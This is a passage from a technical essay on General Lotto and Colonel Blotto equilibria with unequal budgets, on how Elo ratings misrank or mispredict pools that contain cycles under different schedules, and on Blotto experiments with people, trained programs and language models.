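| Low beats High | 33.3% | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| Low's average | 46.3% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Middle's average | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| High's average | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |

All three equilibria have the same pool of bids and the same average win rates, but only one has a cycle.

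The budget-ordered equilibrium never has a cycle between budget groups, whatever the budgets are. This isn't among the published results, but a short argument shows it. Suppose two groups in the same tier have different budgets. The poorer groups' bids get no denser towards the top of the tier, and the richer group fills in what they leave, so its own bids get no sparser. A distribution that gets no sparser towards the top has its average at or below its median, so at most half of the richer group's bids lie below its own budget, which is its average bid. Fewer still lie below the poorer group's budget. Because the richer group's bids are evenly spread across the poorer group's range, that share is exactly the poorer group's chance of winning, which is therefore always less than one half.

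So the theory permits cycles between budgets but doesn't predict them. Inside a tier, a player wins equally often with any distribution that has the right average and stays in the range, so no one has a reason to join the cycle or leave it. Whether a real population cycles would depend on something outside the model, such as how its players came by their strategies. The equilibrium that Artiglio and colleagues single out has no cycle, but they choose it because it is stable when richer players leave, which isn't evidence that real players would end up there.

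### Adding richer players

When Top joined the population, the three lower groups' averages fell, but they kept their strategies and their cycle. The same can happen when the newcomer shares their tier. If Top has a budget of 9, below the threshold of 10.5, instead of 18, it can spread 20% of its bids evenly between 0 and 9 and the rest evenly between 9 and 11.25. The pool is then flat from 0 to 11.25, so all four groups share a tier. Low, Middle and High can keep playing as before, and Middle now beats Top 10% of the time.

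Adding rich players can also remove the boundary between tiers, even if no one's budget changes. If poor players have a budget of 1 and rich players have a budget of 4, the groups are separate and the rich always win as long as they are at most twice as numerous as the poor. If the rich are three times as numerous, the threshold for separation rises to 5, the groups share a range, and the poor win 3.8% of their matches against the rich. At ten to one, they win 9.8%. As the poor's share of the population approaches zero, their win rate against the rich approaches 12.5%, the same rate at which a player with a quarter of its opponent's budget wins the informed duel.

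The poor gain because the rich have to compete with one another. When there are equal numbers of rich and poor players, the rich bid between 2 and 6. When nearly everyone is rich, they bid between 0 and almost 8, so they sometimes bid low enough to lose to a poor player. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, find a similar effect in contests for a limited number of places. Strong and weak contestants choose fair gambles without knowing whether their rivals are strong or weak. As the contest gets more competitive, they take more risk, so selection depends less on ability.

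The win rate between two kinds of player can thus depend on who else is in the pool. For trained agents, this would happen only if they were retrained or otherwise adapted after the pool changed, because agents with fixed strategies would keep the same win rates against each other.

### Whether the tiers are unique

The same budgets can support several equilibria, but Artiglio and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that they support only one way of dividing the players into tiers. *The Population Lotto Game* (2024), the journal version, claims uniqueness in its abstract only for the budget-ordered equilibrium, not for the tiers.

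A proof from a related problem settles the question for any finite number of budgets. Ray and Robson (2012), in *Supplement to "Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking"*, study people who care about their rank in consumption and can take fair gambles with their budgets. They prove that a given distribution of budgets allows at most one equilibrium distribution of outcomes. Their model also assumes that people value consumption for its own sake, with diminishing returns, whereas Lotto players care only about winning. The uniqueness proof doesn't need that assumption, and it can be adapted to the Lotto game as follows.

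Let $H(x)$ be the share of players whose budgets are at most $x$. Fair gambling spreads outcomes around budgets, so the area under $G$ from 0 to any point $c$ is at least the area under $H$. The areas are equal only if no player has bids on both sides of $c$.

Now suppose that the same budgets have two different equilibrium pools, $G$ and $G'$, and let $G$ be the one that is higher just after the lowest bid where they diverge. From that bid on, the area under $G$ is larger than the area under $G'$, which is at least the area under $H$. Some player's bids must therefore fall on both sides of each of these points, which makes $G$ a straight line there. $G$ stays straight up to the next tier boundary, $d$, where the areas under $G$ and $H$ are equal again.

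$G'$ has a lower slope than $G$ just after the point where they part, and the first part of the equilibrium test says its slope cannot rise. $G'$ therefore stays below $G$ up to $d$, and the area under it up to $d$ is smaller than the area under $H$. Fair gambling can't produce a smaller area, so the two pools must be the same.

The group sizes and budgets therefore determine both the boundaries between tiers and every player's average win rate. In every equilibrium with these budgets, Low, Middle and High win 46.3%, 50% and 53.7% of their matches, even if members of the same group play differently.

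## What Elo does with a population that contains cycles

Low beats Middle, Middle beats High and High beats Low, so any single-number rating must get at least one of these pairings wrong. Who plays whom determines which pairings Elo gets wrong and which group it ranks first. For a round robin, the simplest schedule, a short proof gives the order for every win matrix, with or without cycles.

### In a round robin, total wins decide the order

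Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the ratings that make the observed results most probable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains that, at those ratings, each competitor's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Elo updating leads to the same condition. A player's rating rises on average when it wins more than the rating predicts and falls when it wins less, so ratings settle only where predicted and actual wins match.

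Suppose that every pair plays the same large number of games. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that player *i* beats player *j*, and let $W_i$ be the sum of these probabilities over all of *i*'s opponents. The formulas are simplest with ratings $r$ in units of 173.7 Elo points, because the expected score is then $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The condition for the best fit becomes

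$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The sum leaves out player *i*, so it covers a slightly different set of players each time. Adding $\tfrac12 = \sigma(0)$ to both sides, as if each player also met itself, removes the difference:

$$W_i + \tfrac12 = \sum_{j} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = f(r_i).$$

Now $f$ is the same function for everyone, and it always rises. The player with more total wins therefore has the higher rating.

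Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove a slightly more general version in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. Players can have different activity levels, as long as the chance that two players meet is the product of their levels. Elo then ranks players by their average win rate against the field, with more active opponents counting for more.

The proof holds for any win matrix. In a round robin with enough games, Elo can't rank an agent below another that wins less often against the pool. In a Lotto population, average success rises with budget in every equilibrium. Elo therefore ranks such a population in exact order of Lotto budget after such a round robin, however many cycles the population contains.

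The drawback is that the fit uses only the schedule and each agent's total wins, and ignores which opponents the agent beat. In statistical terms, the number of wins is a sufficient statistic, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that Bradley-Terry is the only statistical model of paired comparisons with this property.

### Two wrong favourites out of three

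The ratings of Low, Middle and High in this section are new calculations from the win matrix, not published results. The calculations assume one agent from each group and enough games for chance to even out.

In a round robin, Low wins 8/9 of a game on average, Middle wins 1 and High wins 10/9. Middle's rating is zero by symmetry, and High's rating $x$ satisfies $\sigma(x) + \sigma(2x) = 10/9$, which gives $x = 0.149$. In Elo points, the ratings are about −26 for Low, 0 for Middle and +26 for High.

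| Pairing | Elo prediction | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| High beats Middle | 53.7% | 44.4% |
| Middle beats Low | 53.7% | 44.4% |
| High beats Low | 57.4% | 66.7% |

Elo ranks the groups correctly by budget and by average success, but it predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. All three predictions are off by 9.3 percentage points. The errors are equal because the fit must match each group's total score. If it underestimates Low's score against Middle, it must overestimate Low's score against High by the same amount.

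Ranking Low first, Middle second and High third would get more favourites right, with only the pairing of High and Low backwards. But it would put the group with the fewest wins at the top. No ranking of these three groups both orders them by average success and gets the most favourites right.

Efron's four dice, which aren't in equilibrium, show that the errors can be larger. Die C has the largest budget and the most total wins, and die A has the smallest budget and the fewest. After a round robin, Elo rates C about 10 points above B and D, and A about 10 points below them, so the order again follows the budgets. Elo predicts that A will beat B just under 49% of the time, but A wins two times in three.

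### Each schedule has its own final ratings

Outside a round robin, players face different opponents, so the order of total wins no longer determines the ranking. Hamilton and colleagues study this case by looking for the "final" ratings, at which no player expects to gain or lose points. Elo ratings keep moving after every game, but they tend to drift back towards this point. Hamilton and colleagues prove that each fixed schedule has exactly one set of final ratings, provided that the schedule is connected, meaning that a chain of pairings links any two players. A cycle therefore doesn't stop Elo ratings from settling around one set of values.

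Hamilton and colleagues show that these ratings depend on the schedule unless the win matrix is additive. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the players, called spanning trees. A spanning tree has exactly one path between any two players. The ratings can fit the win rate of every pairing on that path exactly, so the rating difference between the two players is the sum of the log-odds along it. In an additive matrix, every path between the same two players has the same sum. If the matrix is not additive, some pair of players has two paths with different sums, and two spanning trees that each contain one of these paths give different ratings.

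Low, Middle and High have three spanning trees, each of which leaves out one pairing. A win rate of 5/9 is worth 39 points and a win rate of 2/3 is worth 120, so the ratings follow by addition:

| Pairing that never takes place | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and Low | +39 | 0 | −39 |
| Low and Middle | −93 | +66 | +27 |
| Middle and High | −27 | −66 | +93 |

Each group comes first under one schedule and last under another. The agents and their win probabilities are the same throughout.

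Hamilton and colleagues assume a fixed schedule. They note that ratings may not converge when the organiser pairs players by their current ratings, as many chess sites and video games do.

### When the budget order reverses

If only neighbours in budget meet, High and Low never play each other, and Elo puts the three groups in exactly the reverse of their budget order. A complete ban on that pairing is more than the reversal needs. Let High and Low meet $w$ times for every meeting in each of the other two pairings. The condition for High's rating $x$ is then

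$$\sigma(x) + w\,\sigma(2x) = \tfrac{4}{9} + w\cdot\tfrac{6}{9}.$$

All three ratings are equal if $x = 0$ solves this equation. Both values of $\sigma$ are then 1/2, so $w/6 = 1/18$ and $w = 1/3$. If High and Low meet less than a third as often as the other pairs, the order reverses.

| Meetings of High and Low, relative to other pairs | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −26 | 0 | +26 |
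| One half | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| One third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | +23 | 0 | −23 |
| None | +39 | 0 | −39 |

High falls in the ranking because its rating depends on its wins over Low. When the schedule skips those games, High's remaining results are mainly losses to Middle.

More games don't correct the reversed order. If High and Low never meet and the other two pairings have 1,000 games each, Elo rates Low 78 points above High, with a 95% margin of error of about 31 points. That interval excludes a tie, even though High would win two-thirds of its games against Low and do better on average against the pool.

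The likelihood of such a schedule depends on how the organiser pairs agents. Tang and colleagues measured the correlation between opponents' ratings in eight collections of real results. It was 0.57 for Scrabble, 0.40 for online chess and 0.37 for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers. Real schedules therefore favour opponents of similar strength. But in a pool that spans hundreds of points, pairing by rating would do little to keep High and Low apart, because their ratings differ by only 52 points in a round robin. Pairing agents with similar compute would be riskier, because it would separate High and Low by their compute budgets.

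Schedules also change when agents leave. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 205 models that Chatbot Arena had quietly retired by cutting their sampling rates to nearly zero, in addition to 47 on its public list of retired models. The paper also simulates four models whose relative strengths differ between two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Partway through, the mix of tasks shifts from the first kind to the second. If model D retires at the halfway point, the final ranking of all four models differs from their ranking if D stays. Both the schedule and the win rates change in this simulation, so it shows a wider problem than cycles among fixed agents.

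### Copies of an agent

A full round robin can also reverse the order if the pool contains several copies of one agent. Suppose the pool has one Low, one High and four identical Middles, and every pair meets equally often. High wins 4/9 of its games against each Middle and 6/9 against Low, an average of 48.9%. Low averages 51.1%. By the total-wins rule, Low comes first, with a rating of about +6, and High comes last, with about −6.

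Four copies of Middle have the same effect as a schedule in which High and Low meet a quarter as often as each meets Middle. For the same reason, three copies produce a tie, just as a schedule in which High and Low meet a third as often does. With ten copies, Low is rated +23 and High −23.

Elo still ranks the agents correctly by average success against this pool of six, so whether this counts as a misranking depends on whether the copies should be counted separately. The ranking is also consistent with the result about equilibria, because the extra Middles make the pooled bids uneven and the pool is no longer in equilibrium.

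*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding copies of an agent can distort Elo's predictions even without a cycle. In its example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one of each agent, Elo ratings fitted to a round robin give A a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, the paper reports, the prediction falls to about 63%. The many close games against B outweigh the one lopsided pairing, A against C. The paper notes that near copies can enter a pool by accident when developers test variations of one design.

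### What reweighting repairs

Statisticians can correct for an uneven schedule by giving more weight to each game between agents that rarely meet. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the website sampled models of similar strength more often, because those comparisons were the least certain. When fitting the ratings, it divided each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, so that every pair counted equally in the long run.

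Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, explain why this weighting is necessary. When the Bradley-Terry model is false, an unweighted fit gives more influence to pairs that meet often, so different sampling rules can produce different rankings even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. Their method uses the same kind of weights and adds predictions from a language model judge, corrected for the judge's bias.

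According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the platform's policy as of April 2026, reweighting keeps the scores "unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. LMArena, the company behind the platform, has published ranking code that includes a reweighting feature for models with fewer battles. "Unbiased" can only mean that the scores estimate the ratings an equal-weight fit would give, which are −26, 0 and +26 for Low, Middle and High. Reweighting by pair would therefore restore the budget order, but the ratings would still favour the wrong agent in two pairings.

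Reweighting would also leave more noise in the ratings than spreading the games evenly. If High and Low play 100 games and each of the other pairings has 1,000, the reweighted fit counts each of the 100 games ten times, and the 95% margin of error on the 52-point gap between High and Low is about 45 points. It would be about 21 points if the same 2,100 games were spread evenly. If High and Low never meet, there are no games between them to reweight. Giving every pair equal weight also doesn't correct for copies, since four copies of Middle still have four times the influence of one.

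Real leaderboards are already noisy. Sargent and colleagues describe an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics ranking in which the data were compatible with the top model ranking anywhere from 1 to 29. A shift of a few dozen points caused by the schedule would be hard to notice in such a list.

### The gap between tiers has no size

Adding Top to the pool causes a different problem, because Top wins every match against the other three. Any finite rating gap gives Top some chance of losing, so a larger gap always fits the results better and no best gap exists.

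Butler and Whelan give the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fit ratings exist if and only if the competitors cannot be split into two groups where one group won every game between them. Tiers violate this condition by definition. Hamilton and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't help, because its proof uses the log-odds of every pairing, and the log-odds of a certain win are infinite.

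The groups stay in the same order. Butler and Whelan's procedure sets aside the games with certain outcomes and fits the rest, so Low, Middle and High keep their ratings relative to one another however often each has played Top, and Top is placed somewhere above them. In this respect a Bradley-Terry fit is better than a plain win percentage, which would lower High's score if High had played Top more often than Low had.

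People who compile rating lists smooth the data to keep every rating finite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes two ways to do this: adding balanced pseudo-results between all pairs of competitors, or adding games between each competitor and a common "phantom" opponent. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) proposes a version of the second, in which each player wins one fictitious game and loses another against a player of average strength.

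The size of the published gap then depends on the rule and the number of games. Under a rule that adds half a win to each side, a player who wins all 100 games has odds of 100.5 to 0.5, or 201 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 921 points. The table compares this with two other methods for a pair in which one player always wins. The last row uses ordinary Elo updates with a step of 32 and equal starting ratings.

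| Method | Gap after 100 games | Gap after 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win added to each side | 921 | 1,320 |
| One win and one loss for each against an average player | about 830 | about 1,210 |
| Elo updates, step of 32 | about 620 | about 1,025 |

Playing ten times as many games adds roughly 400 points in each row, although neither player has changed. The gap between two tiers is therefore a poor measure of how much stronger the upper one is. Someone who plotted these ratings against compute could mistake a difference in the number of games for an effect of compute.

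Smoothing can even produce a wrong order if some pairs haven't met. Suppose agent X has won all 10 of its games against a weak opponent, agent Y has won all 1,000 of its games against the same opponent, and X and Y have never played each other. Adding half a win to each side of the pairings that took place puts X 529 points above the weak opponent and Y 1,320 points above it. The 792-point gap between X and Y comes only from the difference in the number of games. If the compiler also adds one evenly split pseudo-game between X and Y, the false gap only shrinks to about 390 points.

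High-compute agents are exposed to this error if they play fewer games because they cost more to run. Sargent and colleagues designed their method partly to let evaluators favour cheaper comparisons, so cost does matter when choosing a schedule. In a complete round robin, smoothing every pair equally can't cause the error, because the total-wins proof also applies to the smoothed results.

### Wrong favourites without cycles

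Elo also picks wrong favourites in some pools that have no cycles, such as the three-player family of Bertrand and colleagues. The total-wins rule gives the exact boundary of the problem. If player 1 wins each of its pairings with probability $\gamma$ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$, player 2 has more total wins when

$$(1-\gamma) + \delta > 2\gamma, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta > 3\gamma - 1.$$

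If player 1 wins 55% of its games against each of the other two players, Elo ranks player 2 first when player 2 beats player 3 more than 65% of the time. If player 1 wins 60%, player 2 must beat player 3 more than 80% of the time to rank first. If player 1 wins two-thirds or more, player 2 cannot rank above it, whatever the results between players 2 and 3.

Lanctot and colleagues construct a similar case with three agents that compete in five sports. Agent C finishes ahead of each rival in most of the sports, but Elo gives A and C the same rating because A finishes ahead of B in more sports than C does, which brings A's total level with C's. They treat the sports as voters and compare election rules. Some rules always choose a candidate who beats every rival head to head, if there is one. Others are consistent across groups of voters, so that if two groups separately choose the same winner,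 the combined electorate does too. No deterministic rule does both. The Borda count, which scores candidates by the number of rivals that each voter ranks below them, is of the second type and also ties A and C. In a round robin, Elo ranks players in the same order as the Borda count, so an established voting rule supports Elo's choice of player 2 over player 1.

This defence fails when the schedule is sparse. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in which each player does at least as well as every lower-ranked player against any opponent. Elo would rank them correctly after a round robin, but the schedule in the example has only four pairings: 1 v 2, 2 v 4, 4 v 5 and 5 v 3. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%, so player 2 is rated 154 points above player 5. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of games, so it is rated 798 points above player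 5. This puts player 3 644 points above player 2, even though player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and would also beat player 5 in 99%.

Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and resampled them 100 times to get confidence intervals, a method that Chatbot Arena has also used. The intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart. Such intervals measure how much the ratings would vary between samples from the same schedule, so they can't reveal an error that the schedule causes.

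### Predicting well with a false model

Failures of this kind don't necessarily make Elo a bad forecaster. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on the eight datasets mentioned above, which also include tennis, Go, StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone and the board game Renju. They split the games in each dataset into two halves. If the model were true, players' ratings from one half couldn't improve predictions for the other half when the fit already included ratings from that other half. The extra ratings did improve predictions in most of the datasets, and a more flexible test also found deviations in Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone. They rejected the model for all eight datasets.

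They then compared several systems by how well they predicted each game from the earlier ones. Elo and its relatives Glicko and TrueSkill use one number for a player's strength, though Glicko and TrueSkill also track how uncertain that number is. Another system gives every player several numbers, so it can represent cycles. The most flexible system keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players. In seven of the eight datasets, all except Hearthstone, one of the single-number systems predicted best. On Chatbot Arena the differences were tiny, with an average loss of 0.6607 for Elo and 0.6611 for the system with several numbers, where lower is better and giving each side a 50% chance scores 0.693.

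A forecaster's loss has two parts. One is the error that would remain even with the best possible settings, which is larger for a simple model that is false. The other is the error added by learning those settings from limited data, which is larger for a flexible model. With $N$ players, Elo estimates $N$ numbers, while a table of separate win rates has $N(N-1)/2$. Tang and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, Elo's average learning error per game shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{N/T}$ after $T$ games, even if the model is false and the players change.

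With enough data, the system with several numbers per player predicted Blotto results better than Elo in tests by Tang and colleagues. They generated the results from a table covering every ordered pair of the 1,001 ways to place ten soldiers on five battlefields. The system also did better than Elo on dense sets of Go and chess-variant games, made by keeping only the most active players. Bertrand and colleagues likewise reported better predictions than Elo's from a method that can represent cycles. They used complete tables of win rates, where the difficulty of learning a more complex model matters less than in a sparse record of single games.

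Elo's predicted win rate is off by 9.3 percentage points for each pairing of Low, Middle and High. A win rate estimated directly from $n$ games has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which equals 9.3 points when $n$ is about 29. So with fewer than roughly 29 games per pairing, direct estimates would typically be no more accurate than Elo's predictions. In a pool of 100 agents, if Elo's errors were this large for every pairing, direct estimates would need about 140,000 games in total to match its accuracy.

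Errors may also be much smaller in practice. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, compares each model's win rate against higher-rated, similarly rated and lower-rated opponents with the rate its Elo rating predicts. The two were within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases, and fitting a model's rating separately against each group changed it by 8 points on average. This suggests that the errors depend little on the strength of the opposition. It is weaker evidence about cycles, because opposite errors against opponents in the same group can cancel out. For instance, Low does better than its rating predicts against Middle and worse by the same amount against High, so a check that put both in one group would find no error.

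## Blotto tournaments played by people, trained programs and language models

A Lotto equilibrium can exist with or without cycles between budgets, so we can't predict from the theory how real players behave. Economists and psychologists have run Blotto experiments with unequal budgets, and other researchers have compared strategies from large pools of people and programs.

### Rich and poor players in the laboratory

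In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) gave one player 200 tokens and the other 120 to divide among eight boxes. Whoever put more tokens in a box won it. The players were 128 students at Purdue University, who kept the same role for all 15 rounds.

If both sides had divided their tokens evenly, the richer player would have put 25 in every box against 15 and won all eight. In equilibrium, the poorer player leaves each box empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise bids any amount from 0 to 50 with equal probability. This limits the richer player to 1 − 120/400, or 70%, of the boxes. The richer players in the experiment won 71%. The poorer players often left boxes empty, as the theory predicts, while the richer ones usually bid something on every box. Of all bids, 0.5% were above 50. Both sides made very small and moderately large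 bids more often than they would in equilibrium.

Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, ran a similar experiment with 144 people and also found that players adjusted to their relative strength. They were interested in how people are judged. A complete evaluation would always favour the stronger competitor, but one based on a small sample of performance leaves the weaker competitor a chance. The weaker competitor can improve that chance by giving up some contests, as in General Lotto. An earlier version of the paper, *Distribution of Resources in a Competitive Environment*, adds that the stronger competitor must then vary its effort too.

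Although the averages were close to the theory, individual players were often predictable. In the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, richer players left their allocation to a given box unchanged from one round to the next 52% of the time when they met a random opponent each round, and 18% of the time when they faced the same opponent throughout. For poorer players, the figures were 36% and 24%. Repeating an allocation did not measurably hurt players against changing opponents, but against a fixed opponent, they tended to win more if they varied their allocations. Like a player who meets a random opponent each round, an AI agent that has finished training can keep a predictable habit without harm until someone trains an opponent to exploit it.

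The same students also played under a rule that decided each box by lottery, with each player's chance of winning equal to their share of the tokens in the box. The best strategy under this rule is to divide the tokens evenly, and the richer player should then win 200/320, or 62.5%, of the boxes. The richer players actually won 64%.

Elo fits this second game perfectly, although the experimenters don't discuss ratings. With budgets $b_i$ and $b_j$, player $i$'s odds of winning a box are $b_i/b_j$. The log-odds equal the difference between the two log budgets, so each doubling of the budget is worth 120 Elo points. Blotto doesn't fit this pattern because one extra soldier wins a whole battlefield. Cycles are likely to be weaker when luck plays a larger part in each battle.

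This experiment used only two budgets, and a cycle between budgets needs at least three.

### A cycle among popular strategies on Facebook

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) looked for cycles in data from a Blotto game on Facebook. Each player divided 100 troops among five battlefields, and whoever took more battlefields won. The analysis assumes that players choose at random which group of troops goes to which battlefield, as in Colonel Lotto.

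Three of the eight most popular strategies form a cycle:

| Winner | Loser | Win rate | Why it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 32, 33, 1, 33) | (20, 20, 20, 20, 20) | 100% | Its three large piles all beat 20 |
| (20, 20, 20, 20, 20) | (10, 10, 35, 35, 10) | 100% | Its 20s beat all three 10s |
| (10, 10, 35, 35, 10) | (1, 32, 33, 1, 33) | 90% | Both 35s win, and at least one 10 usually meets a 1 |

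The last strategy loses only when both of its 35s land on the 1s, which happens in one arrangement out of ten.

This cycle is much stronger than the 5/9 cycles of the dice. In a new calculation, a round robin among the three strategies would put (1, 32, 33, 1, 33) about 23 Elo points above the even split, and the even split about 23 points above (10, 10, 35, 35, 10). With gaps this small, Elo predicts that every match is nearly even, but all three results are close to certain, so each prediction is off by 47 percentage points.

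Elo's order would still be right on average for this small pool, but the averages depend heavily on how many people choose each strategy. On Facebook, people played the even split 235 times, (1, 32, 33, 1, 33) 97 times and (10, 10, 35, 35, 10) 58 times. Against opponents in those proportions, the three strategies would win 45%, 74% and 30% of their matches. If the even split and (1, 32, 33, 1, 33) had each other's counts, (10, 10, 35, 35, 10) would rise from last place to first, winning 62% of its matches.

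Tuyls and colleagues found no cycle among the three strategies with the highest win rates. The division (37, 37, 21, 3, 2) beats both (36, 35, 24, 3, 2) and (35, 35, 26, 2, 2), and (36, 35, 24, 3, 2) beats (35, 35, 26, 2, 2). Against all the strategies on Facebook, however, (37, 37, 21, 3, 2) had a win rate of 73%, compared with 74% for (36, 35, 24, 3, 2). A round robin against that field would therefore rate these two almost equally, even though the first has a clear advantage over the second.

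The paper also reports a cycle among three programs that play the board game Go: two reduced versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older commercial program, Zen. One AlphaGo version used only a neural network that evaluates positions, and the other used only a network that proposes moves. The position evaluator beat the move proposer, the move proposer beat Zen, and Zen beat the position evaluator. The AlphaGo versions formed no cycle among themselves, so this one appeared only when Zen, which has a different design, joined the pool.

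### Training programs to play Blotto

Cycles also cause problems during training. Self-play, a common method, trains each new agent to beat the previous one. This works well if an agent that beats the latest one also beats the earlier ones, but in a cycle it can lose to an earlier one.

In Blotto with three areas and ten coins, (2, 4, 4) beats (4, 3, 3), (3, 7, 0) beats (2, 4, 4), and (4, 3, 3) beats (3, 7, 0). Self-play could go round this loop forever, with every new agent beating its predecessor. As with nine soldiers, every division loses to some other one. The two smaller piles in any division hold at most six coins together, so an opponent can beat both with eight coins and ignore the largest pile.

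Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, used this version of Blotto to compare four training methods:

- Self-play trains against the latest agent only.
- The uniform method trains against all earlier agents, with equal weight on each.
- The Nash method trains against a mixture of earlier agents, weighted as in a Nash equilibrium of the games between them.
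- The rectified Nash method takes each agent that this equilibrium uses and trains it only against the agents that it beats or ties.

The rectified method is meant to build on each agent's strengths, so that the population becomes more varied.

They also tested the methods on a game they called differentiable Lotto. Nine customers stand at random points in a square, and each player places servers there and divides one unit of capacity among them. Customers tend to go to nearby servers. A rule fixes how widely each player's servers must spread, so a player can't put everything in one spot. Small changes in a strategy produce small changes in the payoff, so a program can improve its strategy by following the slope of the payoff, which it can't do in ordinary Blotto.

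One agent's win rate is not very informative in a game full of cycles, so Balduzzi and colleagues compared whole populations of agents. Each side knows which agents the other has and picks one of its own at random. The score is the average result when both sides choose the best probabilities for their picks. If each population has one agent that outperforms the rest against every opponent, the score compares those two agents.

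The rectified Nash method did best in both games across a wide range of training budgets. The uniform and Nash methods were about equal, and self-play was worst. However, the comparison counted only the final agent from self-play, while the other methods could use every agent they had produced. This put self-play at a disadvantage in Blotto, where any single division is easy to beat. When the researchers kept all of its agents, self-play slightly outperformed the uniform and Nash methods in Blotto and remained last in differentiable Lotto, but by a smaller margin. Much of its poor result in Blotto therefore came from discarding the earlier agents rather than from failing to find useful ones.

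The paper also proves that any table of advantages between agents is the sum of an additive part, in which each advantage is a difference between two ratings, and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out. Ratings can describe only the additive part. If an advantage is measured as the win rate minus 50%, the additive part accounts for at most 7 percentage points of any result among the three popular Facebook strategies. The cyclic part is a rock-paper-scissors pattern in which each strategy beats the next by 47 points.

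Later researchers found weaknesses in the rectified method. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by a small margin. If the rectified method starts with one of the original three moves, it keeps cycling among them and never finds the fourth. Rock, for example, trains only against opponents it doesn't lose to, such as scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock.

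Their alternative rewards a new agent both for winning and for having a pattern of results unlike those of existing agents. On Blotto with three areas and ten coins, an ideal opponent could gain less against the populations it produced than against those from the Nash and rectified methods.

Blotto players can also learn without training a series of neural networks. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto* (2024) describes an algorithm that simulates repeated play between election campaigns. Each simulated player weights every possible strategy by its total performance so far, so a strategy that beats only the latest opponent gains less weight than one that has done well throughout.

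Self-play can still work very well in games about armies. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on an agent trained by self-play without a population for the online strategy game Generals.io. Over two months, the agent held first place on the public one-on-one ladder and beat the strongest human players. A Generals.io match has many moves, so an agent can respond to its opponent, whereas a Blotto player commits everything at once.

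### People against language models

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports three Blotto tournaments with people and language models. Each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the player who took more states won the match. Each tournament was a round robin, with ties counting as half a win.

The first tournament had 205 valid entries from people. The second had 207 from people and one each from several popular language models. The third had 207 from people and 207 from 26 models. People knew what kinds of opponents each tournament would include and could submit a different strategy for each, but most changed their strategies little.

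People took the top ten places in all three tournaments. The best entry in the third scored 357 points from 413 matches, or 86%. Across all entries in that tournament, people won an average of 4.63 states per match and models won 4.37.

Many of the models' entries were close to an even split, which gives 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth. In the third tournament, 27% of model entries had only one state with more than 11 trips, compared with 7% of human entries. Of all the numbers the models chose, 43% ended in 1. Each model had to give a single answer with an explanation and got no practice games or feedback. The best-placed models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were from 2025, so newer models might do better.

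These near-even entries changed which human strategies did well. The table groups human entries by how many states received more than 11 trips and gives each group's average number of states won per match.

| States with more than 11 trips | Share of human entries, first tournament | First tournament | Second tournament | Third tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5% | 4.36 | 4.63 | 5.62 |
| 7 | 5.4% | 4.47 | 4.72 | 5.58 |
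| 6 | 11.2% | 4.57 | 4.72 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 54.6% | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 12.2% | 4.76 | 4.69 | 4.54 |

The third tournament's order is the exact reverse of the first's. Entries with eight strong states went from scoring below the most common type, which had five, to scoring well above it. Only about three people submitted such entries, so their average alone would be weak evidence, but scores rose in the same way for the larger groups with six and seven strong states.

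Winning more states doesn't necessarily mean winning more matches. An entry with 12 trips in eight states and 4 in the ninth wins about seven and a half states on average against an even split, but only four against (18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 3, 3, 2, 2). If 45% of its opponents chose the even split and the rest chose the second allocation, it would average 5.6 states per match but lose 55% of its matches.

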